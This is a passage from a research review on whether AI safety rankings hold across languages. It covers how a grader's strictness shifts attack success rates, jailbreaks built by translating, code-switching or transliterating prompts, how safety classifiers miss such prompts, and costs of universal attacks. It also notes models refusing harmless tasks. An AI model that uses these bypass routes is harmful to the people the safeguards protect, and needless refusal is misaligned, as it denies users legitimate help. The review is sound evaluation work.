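Changing the grader left three test models in the same order but did not affect their scores equally. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude raised the measured attack success rate by 3.8 points for a Grok model, 3.1 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.8 for DeepSeek. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Gemini raised GPT-4o-mini's rate by 1.3 points and lowered the other two models' rates by about 1 point each. The order held because Grok was more than 20 points behind and the other two were almost 4 points apart.

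Many models in the study were less than 3 points apart. Averaged over the ten languages, the rates ran from 2.3% to 4.4% for the Claude configurations and from 2.9% to 3.0% for DeepSeek. A change of grader that moves one model 3 points relative to another could reorder models this close, even if the prompts, answers and languages stayed the same.

### Strict and lenient graders

Graders can also disagree about what counts as harmful. Neuwinger and colleagues used GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B as their main grader, then had two others regrade a sample of about 2,500 answers that versions of Apertus-8B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to harmful prompts. Agreement with the main grader, measured by kappa, was 0.40 for Llama Guard and 0.46 for Llama-3.3-70B. For refusals of harmless prompts, kappa was 0.90.

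When the two graders disagreed, Safeguard was nearly always the stricter one. Of the 1,134 answers that Safeguard labelled harmful, Llama-3.3-70B labelled 611 safe. Of the 1,362 that Safeguard labelled safe, Llama-3.3-70B labelled only 29 harmful. Safeguard is stricter because it also counts partial help, and information with both harmless and harmful uses, as harmful.

A uniformly stricter grader would usually not change the order of models, but the graders also disagreed more outside English. Agreement between Safeguard and Llama Guard, measured by kappa, fell from 0.53 in English to 0.40 in high-resource languages and 0.31 in low-resource ones. The table shows how many points the attack success rate rose under each grader when the prompts were translated from English.

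| Grader | HarmBench, Apertus-8B | HarmBench, Llama-3.1-8B | WildGuardMix, Apertus-8B | WildGuardMix, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | +4.1 | +5.7 | +5.5 | −0.2 |
| Llama Guard | −1.6 | +8.8 | +5.8 | −2.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +3.5 | +10.5 | +6.3 | +4.0 |

Safeguard's grades showed a clear rise in three of the four cases. Llama-3.3-70B's grades confirmed all three and Llama Guard's confirmed two. Neuwinger and colleagues consider Llama Guard's third estimate too noisy to count against the result. The finding that translation makes these models less safe is therefore fairly well supported.

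The difference between the two models, which determines whether they change places, is much less stable across graders. On HarmBench, Llama's rate rose by 1.6 points more than Apertus's according to Safeguard, 7.0 according to Llama-3.3-70B and 10.4 according to Llama Guard. Both alternative graders are themselves Llama models, which could affect the comparison.

On WildGuardMix, the choice of grader could change which model ranked higher. With Safeguard as the grader, Apertus led Llama by 5.7 points in English (5.0% against 10.7%), and translation erased that lead, leaving the two level. If the English lead were the same under every grader, Apertus would still be 3.4 points ahead after translation with Llama-3.3-70B as the grader, but 2.9 points behind with Llama Guard.

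The same uncertainty applies to the HarmBench reversal between Olmo and Llama-3.3-70B, which Safeguard also graded. Llama is 8.4 points safer than Olmo on the translated prompts, and graders disagreed by about that much over the smaller Llama and Apertus-8B. Nobody has shown that a different grader would close the gap, and Olmo's perfect English score against Llama's 13% makes it unlikely that the reversal is entirely an artifact of grading. A second grader could test this by labeling the same English and translated answers from both models.

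## Comparisons on mixed-language and transliterated prompts

Most of the tests described so far used each language in its standard written form, which leaves out much everyday writing. *Script Gap* (2025), a study of how models sort health messages in Indian languages by urgency, reports that 56% of the messages to one maternal health organization with 41 million patients are in Latin letters. Testing on transliterated and mixed-language text could change the models' safety ranking or just shift all their scores together.

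### Up to ten languages in one prompt

An early test of code-switching, *Code-Switching Red-Teaming* (Yoo, Yang and Lee, 2024), used GPT-4o to combine the ten language versions of each of the 315 MultiJail prompts into one prompt. The combined prompts contained almost eight languages on average. GPT-4o also graded the answers. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, for six of the ten models tested.

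| Model | English | Chinese | Javanese | Code-switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.3 | 6.4 | 8.9 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 18.1 | 21.0 | 26.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.4 | 13.5 | 19.0 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.3 | 19.0 | 28.6 | 33.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.1 | 23.3 | 37.2 | 43.2 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 20.5 | 21.8 | 41.1 | 46.7 |

The six models ranked in the same order in English and in code-switched text, so tau was 1. Ordinary translation did change the order, with a tau of 0.73 for Chinese and 0.87 for Javanese. Code-switching multiplied every model's rate by 1.9 to 2.5, which kept the order but widened the gaps. Qwen trailed GPT-4o by 7 points in English and 21 in code-switched text. On a second set of code-switched prompts, built from machine translations, only GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 changed places, and they were less than a point apart.

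The paper's summary puts the increase over English at 46.7%, but these figures don't support that. The average over the six models more than doubled, from 14.2% to 30.4%, and 46.7% is Qwen's rate on the mixed prompts.

Claude's large lead may not reflect general safety. Yoo and colleagues suspect that Claude was trained on the MultiJail prompts, since most of them came from Anthropic. The ranking also depends partly on how well the models understand the prompts, since Mistral would rank below Qwen if only answers that showed understanding counted.

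*MrGuard* (2025), a paper about a safety filter, mixed English with just one other language because that is closer to real use than mixing eight. Yoo and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often when prompts mixed two languages than when they used one, and that adding more languages raised the success rate further. They tested this on only two models, so the result provides little evidence about rankings.

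### Four changes to the same prompts

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) compared four versions of 385 direct requests from AdvBench in each of 18 languages: a translation, a code-switched version that stayed mostly in English, a transliteration, and a version with the unnatural phrasing that repeated machine translation produces. The study grouped the languages into four levels by how much training text exists for them, and tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya Expanse 8B.

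Each change had its own pattern of weakness:

- **Translation** worked better the less training text a language had. Llama's average attack success rate rose from about 8% in the best-resourced group to over 70% in the two lowest.
- **Unnatural phrasing** did most damage in the middle groups. It raised Llama's rate in Hindi from 15% to 48% and Aya's in Korean from 14% to 51%.
- **Transliteration** succeeded almost every time in some languages with their own script, including Hindi (99%) and Chinese (97%) on Llama. In several languages that already use Latin letters, it almost never worked.
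- **Code-switching** varied least between the four groups.

Ifebi and colleagues report that the kinds of change rank in much the same order for all three models. They don't report whether the models rank in the same order under each kind of change, but their figures for Llama and Aya allow a partial check.

| Prompts | Llama | Aya |
|---|---|---|
| Translated, lowest-resource group (average) | about 80% | about 35% |
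| Code-switched, Yoruba | 82% | 62% |
| Code-switched, Zulu | 85% | 62% |
| Code-switched, Guaraní | 46% | 42% |
| Transliterated Korean | 99% | 98% |

Aya is safer in every row, but its lead shrinks from about 45 points to 1. In transliterated Korean, both models fail on nearly every prompt, so that row can't be used to rank them.

Some of the transliteration results are doubtful. Yoruba already uses Latin letters, so transliteration should hardly change it, yet Qwen's rate fell from 75% on translated Yoruba prompts to 0% on transliterated ones. Losing the accents might matter, but a drop this large may point to an error in preparing the prompts or grading the responses. The reported drops from English also conflict. If Qwen's 0% in Yoruba was 38 points below its English rate, the English rate was 38%. Its Russian rate can't have been 48 points below English, because that would make it negative.

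### Latin script in twelve South Asian languages

*Minionese* found that Latin script made Hindi prompts far more successful. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicJR*, found the reverse when they tested 12 models on 45,216 prompts in 12 South Asian languages. Average jailbreak success fell from 0.755 in native script to 0.416 in Latin script, and to 0.488 when the lines of a prompt alternated between the two.

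The size of the change in score varied greatly between models. The table adds each model's change to its overall score, which gives an approximate result because the overall scores are not exactly the native-script scores.

| Model | Overall success | Change in Latin script | Approximate success in Latin script |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.42 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.58 | −0.35 | 0.23 |
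| Grok-3 | 0.62 | −0.44 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.75 | −0.64 | 0.11 |
| Command-A | 0.87 | −0.59 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 0.90 | −0.02 | 0.89 |
| Sarvam 1 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.96 |

GPT-4o has the lowest score overall, but four of these models rank ahead of it in Latin script. Gemma's success rate dropped by 0.54 more than GPT-4o's, which is more than twice GPT-4o's lead.

The scores behind this reordering mostly don't measure safety. The prompts ask for harmless tasks based on Wikipedia text, with wording typical of jailbreaks added. Each model had to label its own decision as "refuse", "comply" or "abstain", and "comply" counted as a successful jailbreak. A model can therefore get a low score by refusing needlessly. GPT-4o refused 65% of similar tasks that had no jailbreak wording. The differences between models are real, but they reflect willingness to do a harmless task in an unusual format.

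When Pattnayak and Chowdhuri stopped requiring labels and let the models answer freely, ten of the 12 scored between 0.995 and 1.000, and the other two scored above 0.93. Most of these scores are too close to the maximum to rank the models usefully. Hassan and Hossain (2026), in *BanglaVeilGuard*, had the same problem with six written forms of Bangla (Bengali). They counted any answer without a recognizable refusal as a success, and Claude Opus 4.8 and two Bangla models had success rates of 93.8% to 100%. They warn against treating the order of their models as a safety ranking, because the limits on answer length differed between models.

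### Why the results point in opposite directions

*Minionese* and *IndicJR* both include Hindi. Transliteration raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate from 15% to 99% in *Minionese*, but lowered average success from 0.75 to 0.39 in *IndicJR*.

The scoring rules may explain much of this. In *Minionese*, any coherent answer that isn't a refusal counts as a success, even if it is irrelevant. In *IndicJR*, an answer without a valid label counts as an abstention, which is not a success. So if Latin letters confuse a model, its score can rise in *Minionese* and fall in *IndicJR*. Scoring the same answers under both rules would show how large this effect is, but neither team did this.

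The type of prompt differs too. *Minionese* uses direct requests, which can still work when the spelling is clumsy. *IndicJR* adds jailbreak wording, which may stop working when the script changes, as many of the English jailbreaks that Lee and colleagues tested did when translated into Korean.

Separate evidence suggests that transliteration makes text harder for models to understand. In *5-Dialects-BN* (2026), models did worse on ordinary language tasks when Bangla was written in Latin letters. Converting the text back to Bangla script recovered almost none of the loss, so the Latin spelling had discarded information, although the conversion also introduced errors. Models can also make mistakes when they understand the text. In *Script Gap*, they often identified a patient's symptoms correctly from Latin-script messages but still misjudged the urgency.

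### The same Bangla prompts in three written forms

*BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of rankings. It gave six models 1,037 harmful requests, each written in Bangla script, in Latin letters, and in Bangla with about 40% of the words replaced by English, Hindi or Urdu ones. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of requests each model complied with. The last three show the percentage it handled properly, by refusing, redirecting the user or giving only information that reduces harm.

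| Model | Complied, Bangla script | Complied, mixed | Complied, Latin | Proper, Bangla script | Proper, mixed | Proper, Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.3 | 23.3 | 29.6 | 90.7 | 91.9 | 82.2 |
| Command A+ | 32.0 | 34.9 | 17.8 | 80.8 | 76.8 | 69.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 37.2 | 41.1 | 40.5 | 79.7 | 75.3 | 74.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 37.3 | 37.2 | 41.1 | 78.9 | 75.4 | 66.8 |
| TigerLLM | 39.8 | 35.4 | 21.9 | 71.0 | 74.6 | 68.0 |
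| GPT-4.1 mini | 44.2 | 47.5 | 53.0 | 69.0 | 66.9 | 55.9 |

The models' ranking by compliance changes considerably when the prompts are transliterated into Latin letters. Haiku leads Command A+ by almost 8 points in Bangla script but trails it by 12 in Latin letters. The rank correlation (tau) with the Bangla-script order is 0.60 for mixed-language prompts and 0.47 for prompts in Latin letters.

All four reversals in Latin letters involve Command A+ or TigerLLM, which seem not to have understood the text. The test also includes prompts that are merely offensive and deserve a useful answer. The share of these handled properly fell from 71% in Bangla script to 25% in Latin letters for Command A+, and from 76% to 33% for TigerLLM. The other four models keep their order in Latin letters, but each one's compliance with harmful requests rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. The average over all six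 models barely changes (35.8% to 34.0%), so it shows neither effect.

Ranking the models by proper handling gives a steadier order than ranking them by compliance, with a tau of 0.87 for mixed text and 0.73 for Latin letters. Haiku is first and GPT-4.1 mini last in every form. Proper handling is also the more reliable measure, since the two main graders, both language models, agreed on it 82% of the time, compared with only 48% for compliance. The graders sometimes marked a safe redirection as compliance, so a model's percentages for compliance and proper handling can add up to more than 100.

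For models that can read the text, these changes mostly shifted the scores in the same direction without changing the ranking. That conclusion rests on four models and one language. Software produced the mixed and Latin versions, and nobody checked them by hand, so real users' spelling could have a different effect.

Confusion can also make a model look safer than it is when prompts mix languages. In Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, a small multilingual model called Tiny Aya would appear 96% safe on harmful mixed-language prompts, though it actually refused only 66% of them.

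### Safety classifiers in front of the model

Many products also use a separate safety classifier to screen each prompt before it reaches the model and block those it flags as harmful, so their safety also depends on how well the classifier works on mixed-language text.

In *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity*, Yang, Roth and colleagues (2024) ran four classifiers on MultiJail and on Yoo and colleagues' code-switched prompts. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

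| Classifier | English | Other languages | Code-switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-Defensive | 94.5 | 83.8 | 86.3 |
| MD-Judge | 92.3 | 37.1 | 49.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 80.2 | 76.7 | 75.3 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 75.3 | 62.7 | 62.8 |

MD-Judge fell from second place in English to last on mixed text. If every prompt is harmful, false positives are impossible, and the share of prompts a classifier catches is F1/(2 − F1). By that formula, MD-Judge caught about 86% of the English prompts and 33% of the mixed ones. Three of the four classifiers did at least as well on mixed prompts as on fully translated ones, so mixing languages was not the main cause of the drop.

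Mixed-language prompts written by people also cause errors. *Going PLACES* (2026) collected prompts that people had written to test image generators. For 2.13% of them, the classifier ShieldGemma flagged the English translation but not the mixed-language original. ShieldGemma flagged fewer than 10% of the prompts in any form, so it missed more than a fifth of those it would have caught in English. General-purpose models are not a safe substitute, since most scored below 50% in *Indi-RomCoM* (2026) at detecting toxic text that mixed English with an Indian language written in Latin letters.

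Kabir and colleagues tested three classifiers on their Bangla prompts, and the ranking reversed completely. The figures are the percentages of unsafe prompts each classifier let through.

| Classifier | Bangla script | Mixed | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndicGuard | 30.3 | 32.3 | 62.9 |
| PolyGuard | 32.7 | 35.2 | 60.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3 | 60.1 | 51.8 |

Llama Guard 3 ranked first on prompts in Latin letters partly because it was less selective there, flagging 19.8% of safe prompts compared with 1.0% in Bangla script.

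Adding a classifier can also make the safety ranking depend on the script. Kabir and colleagues calculated how often each model would comply with harmful requests if a classifier screened them first. In Bangla script, GPT-4.1 mini with the IndicGuard classifier would comply with 17.4% of requests, compared with 24.3% for Haiku without a classifier. In Latin letters the order reversed, with rates of 33.8% for GPT-4.1 mini with IndicGuard and 29.6% for Haiku alone. Without classifiers, GPT-4.1 mini was less safe than Haiku in both scripts, so ranking the models alone would not have shown this reversal.

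A strong enough classifier can leave models tied in the ranking. When Hassan and Hossain placed their own classifier in front of Claude Opus 4.8 and the two Bangla models, the attack success rate fell to 6.3% for all three.

Training data alone can cause such reversals. Kabir and colleagues trained copies of one small classifier on the same prompts in different written forms. The copy trained on Bangla script scored 87.2 out of 100 on Bangla script and 39.4 on Latin letters. The copy trained on Latin letters scored 44.7 on Bangla script and 80.2 on Latin letters. A copy trained on all three forms scored at least 84 on each.

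## What a claim of safety in all languages must show

Whether GPT-4.1 mini with a classifier is safer than Claude Haiku alone depends on the script users write in. Comparing models across languages raises the same problem on a larger scale. A claim that model A is safer than model B can mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim about A and B | What has to be true |
|---|---|
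| A is safer in English | A's ASR is lower than B's in English |
| A is safer in each language tested | A's ASR is lower than B's in every one of them |
| A is safer on average over users | A's ASR is lower after weighting each language by its share of users |
| A is safer in the weakest language | A's highest ASR in any language is lower than B's highest |

A model that is safer than another in every language tested is also safer in English, on any weighted average and in the weakest language. But a model can be safer on one of these three measures and less safe on the other two, so a better result on one measure doesn't show that it is safer in every language.

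Which claim matters depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone choosing a model for a Swahili health service needs to know how it behaves in Swahili, and its English score is of little use. A company with customers in many countries may care about the average across languages, although a good average can hide poor protection for one group of customers.

Deliberate attackers can translate a request into whichever language works best and translate the answer back. Against them, a model is only as safe as it is in its weakest language, even if none of its ordinary users write in that language. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) similarly argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others. Trying several languages is at least as easy as trying several models.

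### Three languages and three winners

In this invented example, 60% of users write in English, 30% in Hindi and 10% in Swahili. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

| Model | English | Hindi | Swahili | Weighted average | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | 30 | 5.4 | 30 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 9 | 5.7 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 14 | 4.4 | 14 |

A's weighted average, for example, is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.1 × 30 = 5.4. A is the safest model in English, C is the safest on average, and B is the safest in the weakest language. No model is safer than another in all three languages, so the claim about each language would be false for any pair.

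Which model has the lowest average depends on the weight given to each language. If English keeps twice as many users as Hindi, C has the lowest average only while Swahili's share is between 4% and about 29%. A has the lowest below that range, and B has the lowest above it. Yong and colleagues point out that multilingual studies usually weight every language equally, and with equal weights B has the lowest average at 6.7%, followed by C at 7.0% and A at 12.3%. A small language can also contribute more to the average than its share of users suggests, as Swahili does with a tenth of the users but 3.0 of the 5.4 points in A's average.

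An attacker who tries each request in all three languages can succeed more often than the highest rate in any single language. A request then succeeds if it works in at least one language, so the combined rate lies between the highest single rate and the sum of the three. That gives 30% to 37% for A, 9% to 20% for B and 14% to 21% for C. A is certainly the weakest, but B and C could rank in either order, depending on whether the same requests succeed in several languages. GPT-4's widely cited 79% is a combined rate of this kind.

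Comparing models by their weakest language is fair only if every model is scored in the same languages. Yong and colleagues reprint harmlessness scores, where higher is safer, for Llama-2 and ChatGPT. In the eight languages where both models have scores, Llama-2's lowest is 63.5 and ChatGPT's is 79.0, a difference of 15.5 points. But ChatGPT also scored 62.6 in Bengali, and Llama-2 has no score for Bengali or Arabic. Comparing each model's lowest score across all its languages would therefore make Llama-2 look slightly safer.

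### Industry advice on severe risks

The most detailed industry advice is in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The July brief notes that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

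Nobody can test every language in depth, so the Forum suggests three tiers. Languages with many speakers or known threats would get full testing, additional languages would get basic testing, and low-resource languages would get at least a minimum check. These tiers support a claim about ordinary users better than one about attackers, who have the most to gain from the languages that developers test least. The Forum recommends covering more languages in jailbreak tests, because an attacker can use a language that few customers speak.

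For severe risks, the Forum also wants tests to measure uplift, which is how much more someone can do with a model than without it. Measuring uplift could change a ranking, because two models might comply equally often in Swahili while only one gives answers accurate enough to be dangerous. What people can do without a model also varies by language, because web searches in different languages turn up different technical material. The Forum therefore recommends a separate baseline for each language.

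The Forum advises against reporting a single overall score. It asks for separate results by language, by dialect or script where relevant, by type of harm and by method of attack, along with how often raters disagreed. It also recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, since a failure outside English could come from either the model or the classifiers around it. The advice is sensible, but the brief contains no test results and doesn't name any developer that follows it.

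### What developers publish

Developers' own safety figures often combine languages or leave them out. For example, the pooled figures in Anthropic's September 2026 system card can't support a claim about safety in each language or in the weakest one.

Developers often consider both kinds of error together. In July 2026, Anthropic said Claude Opus 5 had high rates of harmless responses to harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. In September, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult harmful requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones. Neither statement mentions a language. Each could be true overall even if, in Hindi, the model had become less safe or more likely to refuse harmless requests.

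A description of the training data can suggest which languages a model can write in, but it doesn't show how safely the model answers in them. For example, OpenAI describes Astra's data as multilingual, with strong English coverage and substantial amounts of text in the official languages of the European Union.

Many developers have published even less. In 2025, Yong and colleagues examined top models on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. Of the 24 with a technical report, 20 supported a wide range of languages, but only 5 of the reports described multilingual safety training and attack testing. Meta's report on Llama 3 gave attack-test results for eight languages, six of them high-resource. Other developers then adapted the model for Indonesian, which was not among the eight. Yong and colleagues recommend that developers issue a disclaimer for languages in which a model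 has had no safety training.

### Joint tests by government institutes

Government institutes have published more detail about individual languages. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In its second joint exercise, the network tested two open models in ten languages, as mentioned earlier, and in its third it tested AI agents.

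In the second exercise, reviewers counted an answer as acceptable only if it was both safe and relevant, so harmless nonsense did not count. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports average acceptability rates of 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other. The better model stayed above 80% in every language and the other above 60%. In Swahili, the gap between them reached 31 points on one type of harm, almost three times the average gap. English was not always the safest language, and on privacy it scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

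These results are hard to turn into a usable ranking. The report names the models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, but doesn't identify which scores belong to which model. The findings come from a single run in each language. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), an early summary of the exercise by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, warns against treating the results as a sign that either model is safe to release.

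The exercise also showed that a correctly translated prompt isn't always as harmful as the original. Reviewers in Canada assessed the Cantonese answers under Canadian law. One prompt was meant to test whether models would help violate the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so an answer that helped would not have broken copyright there.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's third exercise. It tested two models as agents, which use tools such as email and web search to carry out tasks. The exercise had 156 tasks in each of nine languages, covering fraud and leaks of sensitive information. On average, the larger, closed model passed 46% of the tasks and the smaller, open model passed 23%.

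The larger model did better in all nine languages, so this is a real case where the claim about each language holds. It holds even though changing the language affected the two models differently. Only the larger model did better in English than in other languages overall.

Two features of the test weaken the result. With 156 tasks, chance alone could shift the difference between pass rates of 46% and 23% by about 10 points either way. Seah and colleagues note that a 2% difference is only about three tasks. The second problem is that the pass rate measures both safety and competence, because an agent had to complete a harmless task to pass it. Agents failed to complete about 30% of the harmless tasks in English, so the larger model's lead may partly reflect greater skill with the tools.

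### Two public safety tests

MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the jailbreak benchmark described earlier, also runs a general safety test called AILuminate. According to the Frontier Model Forum, it covers 12 types of harm in English, French and Chinese, and MLCommons plans to add Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese. AILuminate can therefore support a claim about three well-resourced languages, but not about a model's weakest language unless it is one of those three.

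The other test ranks models by how much it would cost to break their safeguards. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models in July for FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group. They combined 67 jailbreak techniques into 1,500 attacks and tried them on requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one field, such as chemical weapons.

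Finding a universal attack cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one, if it exists, would cost more than $14,000.

The leaderboard report doesn't say which languages were tested. Its sample requests are in English. Translation is one of the jailbreak techniques, but the report doesn't name the target languages. It otherwise mentions multilingual prompts only in its advice to developers. The ranking is therefore best read as a claim about safety in English.

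A hundredfold difference in cost might well persist in other languages, but that needs testing. In experiments by Atil and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 strongly resisted one jailbreak in English but not in Turkish.

### How much research looks beyond English

The leaderboard does not name its test language, and neither did about half of the English-only papers in the survey by Yong and colleagues. Every paper on other languages named the languages it studied. English appeared nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the next most studied language. Afrikaans appeared in a single paper, which covered about 30 languages.

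Yong and colleagues describe a widening gap between the number of papers that look beyond English and the number that do not. The gap grew mainly because the whole field grew. In 2024, 35 papers looked beyond English and 118 did not, so 23% looked beyond English, almost the same as the 22% for all five years together.

These figures cover only one family of conferences and workshops, and only papers with "safe" or "safety" in their abstracts. Yong and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed work published elsewhere. The survey is better evidence of how unevenly researchers divide their attention than of how much multilingual work exists.

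### What a sample of languages can support

Coverage is narrow partly because testing many languages is expensive. Giving 300 prompts to ten models in 7,000 languages would produce 21 million answers. Computers could collect them, but checking the translations and the grading requires people who know each language. For the second joint exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts into nine languages and reviewed the answers themselves. Tests about weapons are harder still because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, they need native speakers who are also experts in the subject, and export-control laws may restrict who can see the prompts.

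Testers therefore have to sample languages, and how much a sample can show depends on the claim. An average over users is the easiest to estimate. A tester can include every language with many users and a random selection of the rest, with each selected language representing several that the test leaves out. Leaving out all the small languages would be a mistake, as Swahili's contribution to model A's average shows.

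A random sample can also support the claim that A is safer than B in most languages. Suppose B is actually safer in a share *q* of all languages. The chance that *n* randomly chosen languages include none of these is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest share that still fits a result in which A won every time:

largest share = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If A wins in all nine languages tested, as the larger agent did, B could still be safer in up to 28% of the world's languages. If 59 languages are tested and A wins in all of them, the limit falls to 5%, or about 350 languages. Both figures assume that the languages were chosen at random and that the winner in each was identified correctly. The institutes chose their languages for variety and because their staff could read them, so the 28% limit may not apply to their result.

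A sample of languages cannot establish a claim about a model's weakest language, because that language may not be in the sample. But an attack success rate of 30% in one tested language is enough to disprove a claim that the rate is below 10% in every language.

The same limit applies to samples of attacks. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 of their attacks at random, and none was universal against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. By the formula above, fewer than about 0.3% of all attacks built that way would be universal against either model. This estimate doesn't cover attacks in languages missing from the collection.

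Testing more languages creates a further problem, because the highest of many measured rates is usually too high. Suppose a model's true ASR is 5% in each of 60 languages and testers send it 100 prompts in each. By chance alone, the highest measured rate would typically be 10% or 11%. The model would then look less safe in its worst language than an equally safe model tested in only ten.

Testing in stages would reduce both the cost and this error. Timm and colleagues first tried all 1,500 attacks on 40 requests, then retested the promising ones on a new set and used all 360 only for the attacks that did well again. A multilingual test could similarly start with a short automatic test in as many languages as possible, then have native speakers test the languages with the worst results. The second stage would need new prompts, because a language that looked worst by chance would probably look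 better on a new set. The first stage could still miss a language in which the model is unsafe if the automatic grader didn't recognize the harmful answers.

### The minimum to report

To tell which of the four claims a comparison supports, a reader needs at least the following information:

1. The languages tested, including English, with the script or dialect where it matters. If there is an average, the report should give the weight of each language.
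2. Whether the prompts match across languages, who translated them, and whether anyone checked that each one was still harmful. A study that scores only the prompts a model resisted in English should explain how it applied that condition, since the choice can change the models' ranks.
3. How often each model failed to engage in each language, separately from refusals. Atil and colleagues, for example, report only unsafe answers, so a reader can't tell whether a low rate in Bengali came from refusals or from invalid answers.
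4. How often each model refused harmless requests in the same languages.
5. How well the grader agreed with native speakers in each language and, if possible, for each model.
6. The order of the models in each language, with the uncertainty.

Some studies already partly meet the standard for graders. Mondal and colleagues report their grader's agreement with people separately for Hindi (a kappa of 0.84), Bengali (0.84) and Marathi (0.81). Timm and colleagues report errors by model, and their grader missed successful attacks at similar rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%). A multilingual ranking needs the grader's accuracy reported for each model in each language.

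Uncertainty can change the conclusion even when everything else is in order. For two models with ASRs *p* and *q*, each measured on *n* prompts, the 95% margin on the difference is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √([*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / *n*)

If the invented rates for A, B and C came from 300 prompts per language, the results would look like this:

| Language | Order, safest first | Differences larger than the margin |
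|---|---|---|
| English | A, C, B | A is safer than B |
| Hindi | C, then A and B tied | None |
| Swahili | B, C, A | B and C are both safer than A |

The data would show that A is the least safe of the three models in Swahili, the weakest language, but would not clearly separate B from C there. C's 1-point lead over A on the weighted average would also be within the margin of error. It would take about 1,000 prompts per language for the lead to exceed that margin. Matched prompts can reduce that number, because testers can then look only at the prompts on which the two models differ.
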